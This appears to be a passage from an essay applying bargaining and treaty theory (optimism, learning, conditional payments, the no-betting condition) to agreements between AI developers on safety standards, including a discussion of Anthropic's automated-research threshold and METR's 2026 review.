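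In Kolstad and Ulph's model, uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. The members of the four-country treaty don't know γ, but each still knows that the treaty will end if it leaves.

The experiment is evidence against relying on voluntary cooperation under uncertainty, but not against agreeing early. With the widest range of possible thresholds, people who bought only the cheap chips would end up with about €20 each, because catastrophe was almost certain. If a binding agreement had made everyone buy all 20 chips, each would have ended up with €30. They could have signed it without learning more about the threshold.

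Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through the game could keep cooperation from failing. They put 240 people into 40 groups of six, gave each person $40 and let them contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of 10 rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left. The threshold was $120 for some groups and a random amount between $0 and $240 for the others. In round 6, some groups with a random threshold unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132. Only the warning with the narrower range increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably.

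They also report from earlier studies that people facing an uncertain threshold tend to pledge less than the target they propose, and then contribute less than they pledged. However, people contribute more when they know there is a threshold somewhere than when there is none.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, so developers face something like the game with the widest range of possible thresholds. They could agree on a specific capability limit, like the thresholds in the companies' own safety policies. This would make it clear who had broken the agreement. But crossing the agreed limit would not itself cause a catastrophe, as crossing the known threshold does in the game, so the developers would also need a penalty for crossing it.

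### Who is behind the veil in AI?

In all of these models, the parties start from the same beliefs. Finus and Pintassilgo say so and set aside cases where governments believe different models of the world. They mention older research on such cases in economic policy. Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett compared ten models of the world economy and found that governments that coordinated using wrong or conflicting models could end up worse off than if they had not coordinated. No comparable model covers AI developers who disagree about both the danger and their own prospects, so X and Y serve as an illustration here.

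So far, each party has lost 1 under the standard. Suppose instead that the loss depends on who turns out to be ahead. The leader loses 3 because the standard holds back its best product, and the other party gains 1 because it can catch up. A party that thinks it will lead with probability w then expects to lose 4w − 1, which equals 1 when w is 1/2. As before, the standard saves a party 10 if the next generation is dangerous. An outside authority enforces the standard if both parties sign, and there is no standard otherwise.

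| Y's situation | What Y expects the standard to save | What Y expects it to cost | Does Y sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test, with an even chance of leading | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Before the test, 80% sure that it will lead | 2 | 2.2 | No |
| Before the test, certain that it will lead | 2 | 3 | No |
| Before the test, certain that it will not lead | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| After an alarm, certain that it will lead | 5 | 3 | Yes |
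| After a clean result, with an even chance of leading | 0.6 | 1 | No |

X gives danger a probability of 0.6, so it expects the standard to save 6 and signs even if it is certain to lead. The agreement therefore depends on Y, which will sign before the test if it thinks its chance of leading is below 75%. If the parties wait until everybody can see who is ahead, and Y is ahead, they lose the agreement. Waiting caused the same loss in Na and Shin's model.

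But Y has to be unsure whether it will lead. If each party is 80% sure that it will lead, at least one is overconfident, yet Y will still refuse. Both may also prefer to wait for news that they expect to prove them right, like the owners of Hirshleifer's horses. Such optimism can delay a bargain that would benefit both sides. Leaders of AI companies who are confident of winning may lack the uncertainty that early agreement requires.

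A party that thinks the danger is very small may refuse too, however unsure it is about who will lead and so who will bear the burden of the standard. It may still think the standard isn't worth the average burden.

The further ahead the parties look, the less sure they might be about who will lead. A company with a clear lead today knows that a standard for the next generation of models would mainly hold back its own products, but it may have much less idea who will be ahead two or three generations later. Negotiators could therefore try to settle rules for those later models now, even if they can't yet agree on rules for the next generation. This would fail with a leader that expects its advantage to grow, for example because its AI systems are speeding up its own research.

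Payments could help when the leader is already known. If Y is certain to lead, it expects a net loss of 1 from the standard. X gains 7, of which 6 comes from the lower danger and 1 from catching up, so X could pay Y slightly more than 1 to sign. Two companies could do this with money or access to computing power, if competition law allows it. It would probably be harder for rival governments, which may not want to strengthen each other.

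Doubt about who will win is therefore a reason to agree early, provided that the parties share it. Doubt about how dangerous AI is for everyone is a much weaker reason. Y would join the agreement after an alarming test result even if it was sure to lead, and would stay out after a clean result even if it had only an even chance of leading. Y also still has its earlier reason to wait for the test.

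X and Y can resolve their two doubts at different times. They could sign while still unsure who will lead, settle how to share the costs, and let the test determine how strict the standard is. This is close to joining first and acting after learning, which did well in Finus and Pintassilgo's model but badly in Kolstad and Ulph's, where members could leave the work to others once the danger was clear. X and Y would have less opportunity to do that because the standard needs both of them. If Y then discovered that it was ahead and its estimate of the danger was 0.2, it would still gain 1 by leaving, so the agreement would need a penalty of more than 1 for withdrawing.

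## Waiting to persuade the other side

Two developers that would both gain from a common standard still have to agree on how to divide the burden, such as whose products it holds back and who pays for the audits. If each expects to be in a stronger position next year, each may put off the deal in the hope of better terms, though they can't both end up stronger.

The economist John Hicks used this argument to explain failed wage bargaining in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and later writers used it to explain why some lawsuits reach court. In a model that William Landes and Richard Posner developed in the early 1970s, a plaintiff and a defendant can settle today or leave the decision to a judge tomorrow. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, a survey of the research that followed, gives the condition under which no settlement satisfies both:

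p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the probability that the plaintiff will win, c₁ and c₂ are their costs of going to court, and J is the sum at stake. Suppose J is $100,000 and each side would spend $10,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning expects to come away with $60,000. A defendant who puts that chance at 40% expects to lose $50,000, costs included, and won't pay more than that to settle. So they go to court, although both know it will cost them a total of $20,000.

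In bargaining theory, *optimism* is the amount by which the parties' beliefs about their own prospects add up to more than is possible. For example, if a plaintiff gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning and the defendant gives itself 0.6, the total is 1.3, so their optimism is 0.3. In this example, the costs of going to court would outweigh any optimism below 0.2.

### Why lasting optimism need not delay a deal

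In the lawsuit example, the parties can wait only until the next day. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that the conclusion can reverse when the parties have longer to bargain.

In his model, two parties divide a dollar. In each round, one party, chosen at random, proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the dollar loses some of its value and they try again. A party's probability of being chosen represents its bargaining power, because the proposer can keep whatever the other would lose by waiting.

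Suppose two parties have two rounds to agree on how to split a dollar, which will be worth only 70 cents in the second round. Each is certain that it will make the second offer, which the other will have to accept or get nothing. Each therefore wants at least 70 cents in the first round, and they can't agree because those demands add up to more than a dollar.

If the same parties have four rounds, and the dollar loses 30% of its value each time, we can find the outcome by working backwards. In the third round they disagree, for the same reason as before. In the second round, each knows that a refusal means waiting two more rounds, so each would accept 49% of what is left and the proposer would keep 51%. In the first round, the most either can hope for by waiting is that 51%, which is worth about 36 cents today. Their two demands add up to less than a dollar, so the parties agree at once,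 though they are just as optimistic as before.

Yildiz's *immediate agreement theorem* generalizes this. If the parties will stay optimistic for long enough, and don't change their beliefs during the negotiation, they agree in the first round. If each round of delay reduces the value by 1%, 70 rounds of optimism are enough, according to the theorem's formula. Optimism about later rounds reduces what a party can gain by proposing in the next one. If both parties will have high hopes next round, whoever proposes then will have to give the other nearly everything the other hopes for, and will gain at most about 1% of the value by being the proposer. Even if both parties are certain of getting that gain, it doesn't make up for the 1% lost by waiting.

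The theorem covers optimism about a party's share of a later agreement. Yildiz points out that a party may instead be optimistic about what it can get without an agreement, and may then wait no matter how long the other party's optimism lasts. An AI company that expects to win the race outright is in that position, so the theorem doesn't imply that confident developers will sign an agreement.

### Expecting the evidence to prove one right

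The parties have a new reason to wait if they expect to learn something. Someone who believes a claim expects the evidence to support it, and so expects the evidence to win over people who doubt it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove a general version of this in *Information Validates the Prior*. Under certain conditions, two people with different priors each expect new information to move the other's estimate, on average, towards their own prior, and more informative evidence to move it further. The conditions always hold when the question has only two possible answers, such as "dangerous" and "harmless".

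X and Y's test shows how this works. Y's estimate of the danger will rise from 0.20 to 0.50 after an alarm, or fall to 0.06 after a clean result. X gives the alarm a probability of 0.56, so on average X expects Y's estimate to end up at

0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.06 = 0.31.

Y thinks a clean result is more likely, and by the same calculation expects X's estimate to fall from 0.60 to 0.46. Each party expects its own estimate to stay the same on average.

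| Accuracy of the test | Where X expects Y's estimate to end up | Where Y expects X's estimate to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Both parties therefore expect the test to narrow the gap between their beliefs, and each expects the other's belief to change more than its own. As Kartik and colleagues note, a particular result can still widen a disagreement. The calculation also assumes that X and Y trust the test equally. If Y suspected false alarms, Y would expect much less from the test.

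### How long the parties wait

Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, adds learning to the bargaining game. The parties don't know how often chance will favor each of them, and they revise their beliefs as they watch who gets to make the offers. After t rounds, in m of which party 1 has made the offer, party i puts the probability that party 1 will make any given later offer at

(mᵢ + m) / (t + n).

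The numbers mᵢ and n describe what party i believed at the start. Suppose n is 10, m₁ is 8 and m₂ is 2. Each party then begins as if it had already seen ten rounds and made the offer in eight of them. Each thinks it has an 80% chance of making any given offer, so their optimism is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The larger n is, the more firmly the parties hold their initial beliefs.

Write Δ for m₁ − m₂, which is 6 here. After t rounds, optimism is

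Δ / (t + n),

whoever has made the offers. It shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. Yildiz proves that there is a settlement date, which both parties can work out at the start, before which they never agree and at which they always do. They wait while the other side is still learning fast enough to be worth persuading. If δ is the share of the value that survives one round of delay, they have certainly stopped waiting once optimism falls by no more than (1 − δ)/δ per round.

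With δ = 0.99, this cutoff is 0.0101. Optimism drops by 0.01 between dates 14 and 15, from 0.25 to 0.24. This drop is just below the cutoff, so by the paper's first theorem the parties agree by date 13. The lower bound on the settlement date is the point at which optimism falls by twice the cutoff per round, about date 6.7 in this example. Yildiz corrected this bound in the 2010 survey after a colleague found an algebraic mistake. Solving the model round by round gives a settlement at date 11, a figure that neither paper reports.

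At date 11, optimism is still 0.29, almost half of what it was at the start. It does not become negligible, meaning too small to cause delay in any version of the model, until date 584. So the parties settle long before they agree about their prospects. They settle when neither expects the other to change its mind quickly enough to make another round of waiting worthwhile.

Parties settle sooner when they hold the same beliefs more firmly. Suppose n is 100 and Δ is 60, as if each party had seen 80 of 100 rounds go its way.

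| | n = 10, Δ = 6 | n = 100, Δ = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fall in optimism from date 1 to date 2 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Settlement date | 11 | 0 |
| Optimism when they settle | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Date when optimism becomes negligible | 584 | 5,840 |

The firmer parties agree at once because neither has much hope of persuading the other. This suggests that two entrenched opponents may reach a deal more easily than two open-minded ones, as long as each can see that the other is entrenched.

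Waiting until date 11 costs the less firm parties about 10% of the dollar's value. They know this in advance but still can't agree to split the dollar today, because each expects to get about 63 cents at date 11, which is worth 56 cents today, and two claims of 56 cents add up to more than a dollar. An outsider who thought them evenly matched would expect each to get only about 45 cents, in today's value, from waiting.

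More patient parties wait longer, and the delay has no upper limit as δ approaches 1. But the share of the value they lose shrinks towards zero, because each round of waiting then reduces the value very little. Yildiz estimates that this kind of delay can destroy roughly 17% of what the parties are dividing. If the delay also exposes them to a catastrophe, they could lose far more.

### Deadlines, elections and larger groups

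Optimism is one possible explanation for why negotiators often settle at the last minute. The party that makes the last offer before a deadline can take nearly everything, because the other gets nothing by refusing. If both expect to make that offer, they may hold out until then. Suppose each is 80% sure of making the last offer, nothing will change their minds, and each round of delay again reduces the deal's value by 1%. By a formula in Yildiz's survey, they will wait for the last round if it is up to 46 rounds away, and can lose 37% of the value. If 70 or more rounds remain, the immediate agreement theorem applies and they sign at once. A negotiator who sets a near deadline to force a deal might therefore delay it.

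Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, find a similar effect before elections. In their model, each party's bargaining power changes only when something important happens, and both parties can see the current balance. An election may shift that balance and then settle it for years. Suppose each party expects to hold three quarters of the bargaining power after the vote, and a deal made then would keep more than two thirds of its present value. Each then expects waiting to bring it more than half of that present value, and no deal today can give both that much, so they can't agree before the vote. Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew, who found that between 1947 and 1990 the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one.

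Right after an election, the winner can get terms that closely reflect its new power. As the next election approaches, the loser can credibly threaten to wait for it, so the winner has to offer more, until no offer is enough. An uncertain deadline causes less delay than a fixed one, because the parties can't plan to settle just before it.

With more than two parties, even lasting optimism can delay a deal. Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, gives an example with three parties dividing a dollar over five rounds. A deal needs everyone's consent, each party is certain that it will make every offer, and only 57% of the value survives each round. Whoever proposes in the second round will keep 60% of what is left, because the other two will settle for 20% each. Each party expects to be that proposer, so each demands about 34 cents in the first round. The three demands add up to about 103 cents,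 more than the dollar available, so the parties wait.

In long negotiations, Ali finds this problem only when optimism is extreme. The parties' estimates of their own chances of making the next offer have to add up to more than about 2. Three developers would each need to be more than two-thirds sure of making it, but with six developers, just over one-third each would be enough. So a group can meet this condition without any member being especially overconfident. Delays are short if the parties can make new offers quickly. With six parties and 1% of the value lost per round, a deal would be delayed by less than five rounds even if every party were certain of making the next offer. If offers are far apart in time, Ali shows that delay can destroy more than half of the value. Ali also finds that majority rule may work better than unanimity, though a majority of AI developers could bind the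 rest only if somebody had the authority to enforce its decision.

### Do real negotiators do this?

Much of the evidence comes from legal disputes. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages about the case, and each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. A close guess earned a reward. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. The outcome counted towards their course grades. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560.

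Half of the pairs also had to think about the weaknesses in their own case and list them before they negotiated.

| | Ordinary pairs (26) | Pairs that listed their own weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the gap in the ordinary pairs came from being the plaintiff or the defendant, not from different experience or information. Economists call this a *self-serving bias*. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude from their own and related studies that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively, and that it causes negotiations to fail. They also report it among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating salaries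 in Pennsylvania.

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. In earlier experiments by Babcock and colleagues, people who learned of it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Yildiz's models make a similar assumption, that each party knows the other disagrees and considers the other too optimistic. The result for listing weaknesses comes from only 49 pairs of students, some of whom may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

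Professionals are overconfident too, though perhaps less so. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) cites a survey in which American lawyers with at least ten years' experience gave themselves a 63% chance of reaching a goal they had set for a case, but reached it 55% of the time. The economist Yasutora Watanabe fitted a model of optimism and learning to Florida malpractice cases from 1985 to 1999. According to Yildiz, Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially gave themselves a 96% chance of winning, that defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30%, and that plaintiffs won about half the time. The model predicted an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, fairly close to the actual 7.4. But Watanabe inferred the parties' beliefs from their behavior instead of asking them, so a model built on private information might also fit.

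Optimism doesn't fully explain why negotiations fail. Parties settle more often when an arbitrator must choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator can pick any figure, and the economists Henry Farber and Max Bazerman argued that optimism can't explain the difference.

If a role can produce a $20,000 disagreement within an hour, some of the apparent difference in priors between a developer and its regulator may come from their jobs. It might help for each to write down the weak points of its own position before they negotiate. This probably wouldn't have helped the worried and skeptical forecasters in the 2023 study much, since they had no deal to bargain over and could already summarize each other's arguments well.

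### Which AI disputes fit the theory?

Yildiz's theorems are about parties who disagree over their own bargaining power. Two disputes in AI fit that description fairly closely, although none of these papers discusses AI.

One disagreement is over who will lead. Two companies may both expect to have the better model next year, and each may think the other will accept worse terms once it sees the results. Both see the same new releases, revenue figures and benchmark scores, so they learn from shared evidence, as the parties do in the theoretical model. The theory predicts that once it is clear who is ahead, they will reach a deal that favors the leader. That requires terms flexible enough to compensate the leader. A fixed rule that mainly burdened the leader would lose its support, as the argument for agreeing behind a veil of uncertainty holds.

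In the model, learning slows steadily, but each new generation of AI could restart it. Yildiz notes that parties who expect no news for a long time may be able to agree at once but unable to once news starts to arrive. Developers may therefore do best to negotiate soon after a round of releases, when the next one is still far off.

The other dispute that fits Simsek and Yildiz's model is over whom regulators will back. A company that opposes binding rules and a group that wants them may each expect the next election to bring in a government on its side. Both would then have the same reason to hold out as the parties in the model, even if they agreed about how dangerous AI was.

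A dispute about the danger itself is different, because danger threatens both parties and gives neither an obvious bargaining advantage. Such a dispute causes delay only if other conditions also hold, which the example of X and Y can illustrate. Suppose an outside authority will enforce the standard once both sign, no danger comes before the test, and X can pay Y to sign. As before, the standard costs each party 1 and saves it 10 if the next generation is dangerous. Suppose also that if they wait for the test, they will then sign and split the total gain equally.

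After an alarm, X expects to gain 7.57 from the standard and Y expects to gain 4.00, so X pays Y 1.79 to equalize their gains. After a clean result, X expects to gain 1.73 and Y expects to lose 0.41, so X pays 1.07. X thinks an alarm is more likely than Y does, so X expects to pay more on average (1.47) than Y expects to receive (1.30). Both would be willing to sign today for any payment between those two figures. Their disagreement about the danger makes the early deal easier, even though each expects the test to move the other toward its own view.

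Suppose instead that the result decides which side a powerful regulator backs. After an alarm, the regulator backs X, and Y has to pay X 1.5 as part of the deal. After a clean result, it backs Y, and X has to pay Y 1.5.

| What happens after the test | X's payment to Y after an alarm | X's payment to Y after a clean result | Average payment X expects | Average payment Y expects | Can they sign today? |
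|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They split the gain equally | 1.79 | 1.07 | 1.47 | 1.30 | Yes |
| A regulator backs whichever side the test supports | −1.50 | 1.50 | −0.18 | 0.54 | No |

In the second case, X expects to receive 0.18 on average by waiting and Y expects 0.54. No payment today can give both what they expect, so they wait. A dispute about danger therefore delays a deal in this way only if each result would improve the terms for the party that expects it. That could easily happen, since an alarming test might turn the public and legislators against a reluctant developer, and a run of clean results might leave a worried government without support for its demands.

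Vasserman and Yildiz's model of lawsuits resembles this second case. The parties disagree about a fact, whether the judge will find the defendant liable, and decisive evidence may turn up at any time before the trial. They settle as soon as it does. Until then, they wait only while their combined cost of waiting another period is less than the product of three numbers: the chance that the evidence turns up in that period, their optimism, and the settlement it would lead to. For example, with a 5% chance each month, optimism of 0.36 and a settlement of $100,000, they will wait as long as a month's delay costs them less than $1,800 in total.

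Waiting is less attractive if some of the danger comes before the test. By their own estimates, X and Y together gain 0.72 from waiting for the regulator to take sides. If a share f of the danger falls before the test, X loses about 6f by waiting and Y loses about 2f. Their combined loss exceeds the gain when f is more than about 9%, and they can then sign today. So optimism should delay agreement less when both parties think the danger is close, unless one of them thinks there is hardly any danger.

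Vasserman and Yildiz also find that parties have a reason to delay agreement when a period of intensive evidence-gathering is coming, and suggest that courts schedule it early. The same probably applies to AI evaluations. If two governments know that a major joint test is due in a year, each may wait for the result it expects, and holding the test sooner would shorten the wait.

Developers differ from the parties in these models in two ways that could make delay worse. First, the parties in the models only watch events, whereas a developer can try to improve its position by building faster during the talks. Bargaining would then speed up the race that the standard was meant to slow. Second, the models assume that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge, but developers can't see each other's beliefs. A party gets better terms when the other believes it is optimistic and unlikely to change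 its mind, so Yildiz expects parties whose beliefs are private to try to build a reputation for both. When the head of an AI company sounds certain of winning, that may be partly a bargaining position.

All of these delays depend on the kinds of contract the parties can sign. In the example with settlement at date 11, each party expected waiting to be worth 56 cents, and no fixed split of a dollar could match that for both. But suppose they agreed at the start to give the whole dollar to whichever of them is picked at random in the next round. Each is 80% sure of being picked, so each would value that deal at about 79 cents. *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, a 2002 paper by Yildiz, considers two people bargaining over how to share the risk in their assets. It proves that agreeing immediately is always an equilibrium if they can sign contracts that depend on whatever they disagree about. One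 of the two will lose such a bet, and Mongin would call their agreement on it spurious. But if X expects a test to raise an alarm and Y expects a clean result, neither has a reason to wait for the result before signing a deal whose terms depend on it.

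## Standards that depend on future test results

X and Y can agree today on what each will do after either test result, even if they disagree about which result is more likely. A *conditional standard* starts, tightens or relaxes when a stated event, its *trigger*, occurs. The parties' disagreement can also help them agree on a standard, because one may expect little burden from a promise that the other considers valuable.

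### Paying for an early start

With outside enforcement and no danger before the test, X gains 0.76 if the standard starts now instead of after an alarm, and Y loses 0.28. X can therefore pay Y any sum between 0.28 and 0.76 to sign today, and each is better off by its own estimate.

X could instead promise to pay only if the test is clean. Y thinks a clean result is 68% likely, so a promise of 0.41 is enough to offset Y's loss of 0.28. X thinks a clean result is only 44% likely, so it can promise up to 1.73 before the expected cost reaches 0.76.

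| When X pays Y | Payments both would accept | Example | X's expected gain | Y's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the result | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Only after an alarm | 0.88 to 1.36 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Only after a clean result | 0.41 to 1.73 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

If X pays Y 1 after a clean result, Y recovers exactly what the standard costs it. Both parties prefer this to a certain payment of 0.5, because Y expects to receive the money and X expects not to owe it. A payment due after an alarm has the opposite effect, because X thinks an alarm is more likely than Y does.

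X would also have a reason to keep its promise. After a clean result, X still puts the danger at 0.27 and values keeping the standard at 1.73, while Y would want at least 0.41 to accept it. These limits are the same as before the test, so the parties could postpone this bargain until the clean result arrives, but the price would then depend on who had the stronger bargaining position. If both are optimistic about their future positions, they may fail to agree today on any deal that leaves the price open.

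### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Payments that depend on a test are a simple case of a more general result. Suppose two parties set up something to act for them both, such as a joint regulator or a shared AI system, and choose its policy in advance. The policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that a policy has this property exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, each of its decisions maximizes

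w₁ × P₁ × (party 1's expected payoff) + w₂ × P₂ × (party 2's expected payoff).

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each party's prior gave to the observations so far, so influence shifts towards whoever predicted them better. Each party's expected payoff uses its own updated beliefs. If the parties have the same prior, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights never change, by an older theorem of Harsanyi's.

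Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the color, but both would prefer that the robot give the whole cake to whoever is right about it. Each expects 27 from that policy (90% of 30), but only 20 from an equal split.

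Under the theorem, if X and Y start with equal weights, X's share rises to 64% after an alarm and falls to 39% after a clean result. Even an endless run of alarms would only bring it to 75%, and an endless run of clean results to 33%, so test results can't remove all of either party's influence. The weights matter when the parties want different things, as they do after a clean result, when X wants to keep the standard and Y wants to drop it. X's gain from keeping it is 1.73, which becomes 0.76 when multiplied by the 0.44 chance X gave a clean result. Y's loss, multiplied by the chance Y gave that result, is 0.28. If no money changes hands, a Pareto-optimal policy would therefore keep the standard unless Y started with more than 2.7 times X's weight.

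The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's priors and have already taken them into account. Critch and Russell also warn that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. This seems like the main weakness for a treaty, since a government that predicted badly would lose influence and could then leave. Leaving a jointly owned AI system might be harder. Critch wrote the paper mainly to make such joint ownership attractive enough to keep nations from racing to build separate systems.

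### Deals that are only bets

Some economists object that such gains can be illusory. In the cake example, an equal split gives Alice and Bob a total of 40, while the bet gives them a total of 30 whatever the color. They both like the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong.

X and Y could make a bet like this without any safety standard. Suppose Y pays 1 to X after an alarm, and X pays 1 to Y after a clean result. X expects to gain 0.12 and Y expects to gain 0.36, even though whatever one wins, the other loses. Doubling the stakes would double both expected gains.

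Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a way to tell such bets from useful deals. A deal meets their *no-betting condition* if

- every party it affects prefers it, by that party's own beliefs, and
- there is some single belief at which all of them would still prefer it.

Nobody has to hold the shared belief. In one of their examples, two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. The bet fails because one expects to gain only if the probability is above a half and the other only if it is below, so no shared estimate would make both want it. In another, an entrepreneur who is 90% sure of success sells half of her company's profits to an investor who thinks success is only 30% likely. They also disagree, but both would still want the deal if they shared either estimate, because it spreads the risk.

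X and Y's deal with the refund passes because, at a shared belief of 0.6, X gains 0.32 and Y gains 1.20 compared with waiting for the test. Both can gain because the early standard leaves both better off if the danger is real and the test misses it, X by 8 and Y by 10 after the refund. The side bet never leaves both better off, so no shared belief can justify it. The same is true of the audit agreement that a worried government and a confident developer both signed because each expected it to work against the other.

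An outsider who knows the payoffs can check the second part of the condition without knowing what anyone believes. This is useful in AI, where companies have reasons to hide or misstate their estimates. But passing this check doesn't show that a deal is good. If Y's estimate of 0.2 is right, starting early instead of waiting lowers the two parties' combined payoff by 0.56, whoever pays whom.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) considers a stricter test, in which each party must gain according to *every* party's belief. The early start fails this test because Y believes X would lose by paying for it. If the alternative were no standard at all, the same deal would pass, since at a belief of 0.2 X would gain 0.32 and Y would gain 1.68. The result therefore depends on what the parties would do without an agreement. The paper also shows that two deals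 can each meet the no-betting condition even when their combination doesn't, so negotiators who amend a standard step by step would have to check the combined deal.

### If-then commitments

AI companies already have conditional rules, though mostly without payments. These are usually called *if-then commitments*, which a 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky helped to popularize. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, already committed the company to pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability weren't ready in time. GovAI also says that such company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

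Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes similar triggers at OpenAI ("high" and "critical" risk levels) and Google DeepMind ("critical capability levels"). Mengesha objects that each set of triggers governs one company and treats each hazard separately. Nobody has agreed in advance what the companies would do together if, for example, a cyberattack disabled the safety systems of biology laboratories.

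Some clauses depend on what rivals do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. A clause like this makes sense in an assurance game. In X and Y's payoff table, X loses 8 by following the standard alone and 6 if both skip it, so being allowed to stop reduces X's loss by 2 if Y skips. X can therefore promise more. Mengesha, however, counts the clause as a relaxation of commitments that does nothing to improve safeguards. And if every developer had such a clause, one breach, or one mistaken report of a breach, could release them all from their commitments.

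Companies also revise the triggers themselves. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The May 2026 version changed the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the threshold for automated AI research had also changed since the previous report. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Revisions can reflect learning and fix bad thresholds, but a competitor can't rely on a trigger that the company can rewrite at will. A shared standard could allow revisions only by mutual consent, or only for models that nobody has started to train.

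### Anthropic's research threshold in November 2026

It can be hard to tell whether a trigger has been met. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates AI research. It is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. "Twice" means two years of progress in one year, not a doubling of the researchers' productivity.

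In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

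METR's estimate did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the estimate as progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public report and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version. In its stock market filing, Anthropic still said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

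On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's report on its newest model, dated one day earlier, said the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

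The words "or expect" let the trigger take effect before the danger arrives, which is valuable if safeguards take months to build. But they also make the trigger depend on disputed priors again. Suppose X and Y agree to adopt a standard once the probability of danger is above 0.4. Before the test, X would say that this condition had been met and Y would say that it hadn't, without either misreading the agreement. If they instead agree to adopt the standard when the alarm sounds, they can't disagree about whether that has happened. A shared standard should probably use observed events where it can, and leave expectations to somebody whose judgment all the parties have accepted in advance.

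Anthropic made the decision about its own threshold, and the consequences were fairly mild. Its plan for models beyond the threshold includes ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work that AI systems search for problems, and outside review of its risk reports, but not a pause. A company that had to stop training at 2.0 would have a much stronger reason to argue for 1.97, and its competitors would have a stronger reason to doubt it. Anthropic's policy suggests improving on this by adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding safeguards. Much less would then depend on a single disputed number.

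### What makes a trigger work

X and Y trust their test equally, but they would still disagree about how sensitive it should be. To cut the rate of missed dangers by one percentage point, X would accept up to 13.5 extra points of false alarms, while Y would accept only 2.25. If an adjustment cut the miss rate from 20% to 10% but raised the false alarm rate from 20% to 50%, X would accept it and Y would refuse. Y would accept it if the false alarm rate rose only to 40%. False alarms may also do damage that the payoffs leave out. Mengesha notes that they reduce a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen.

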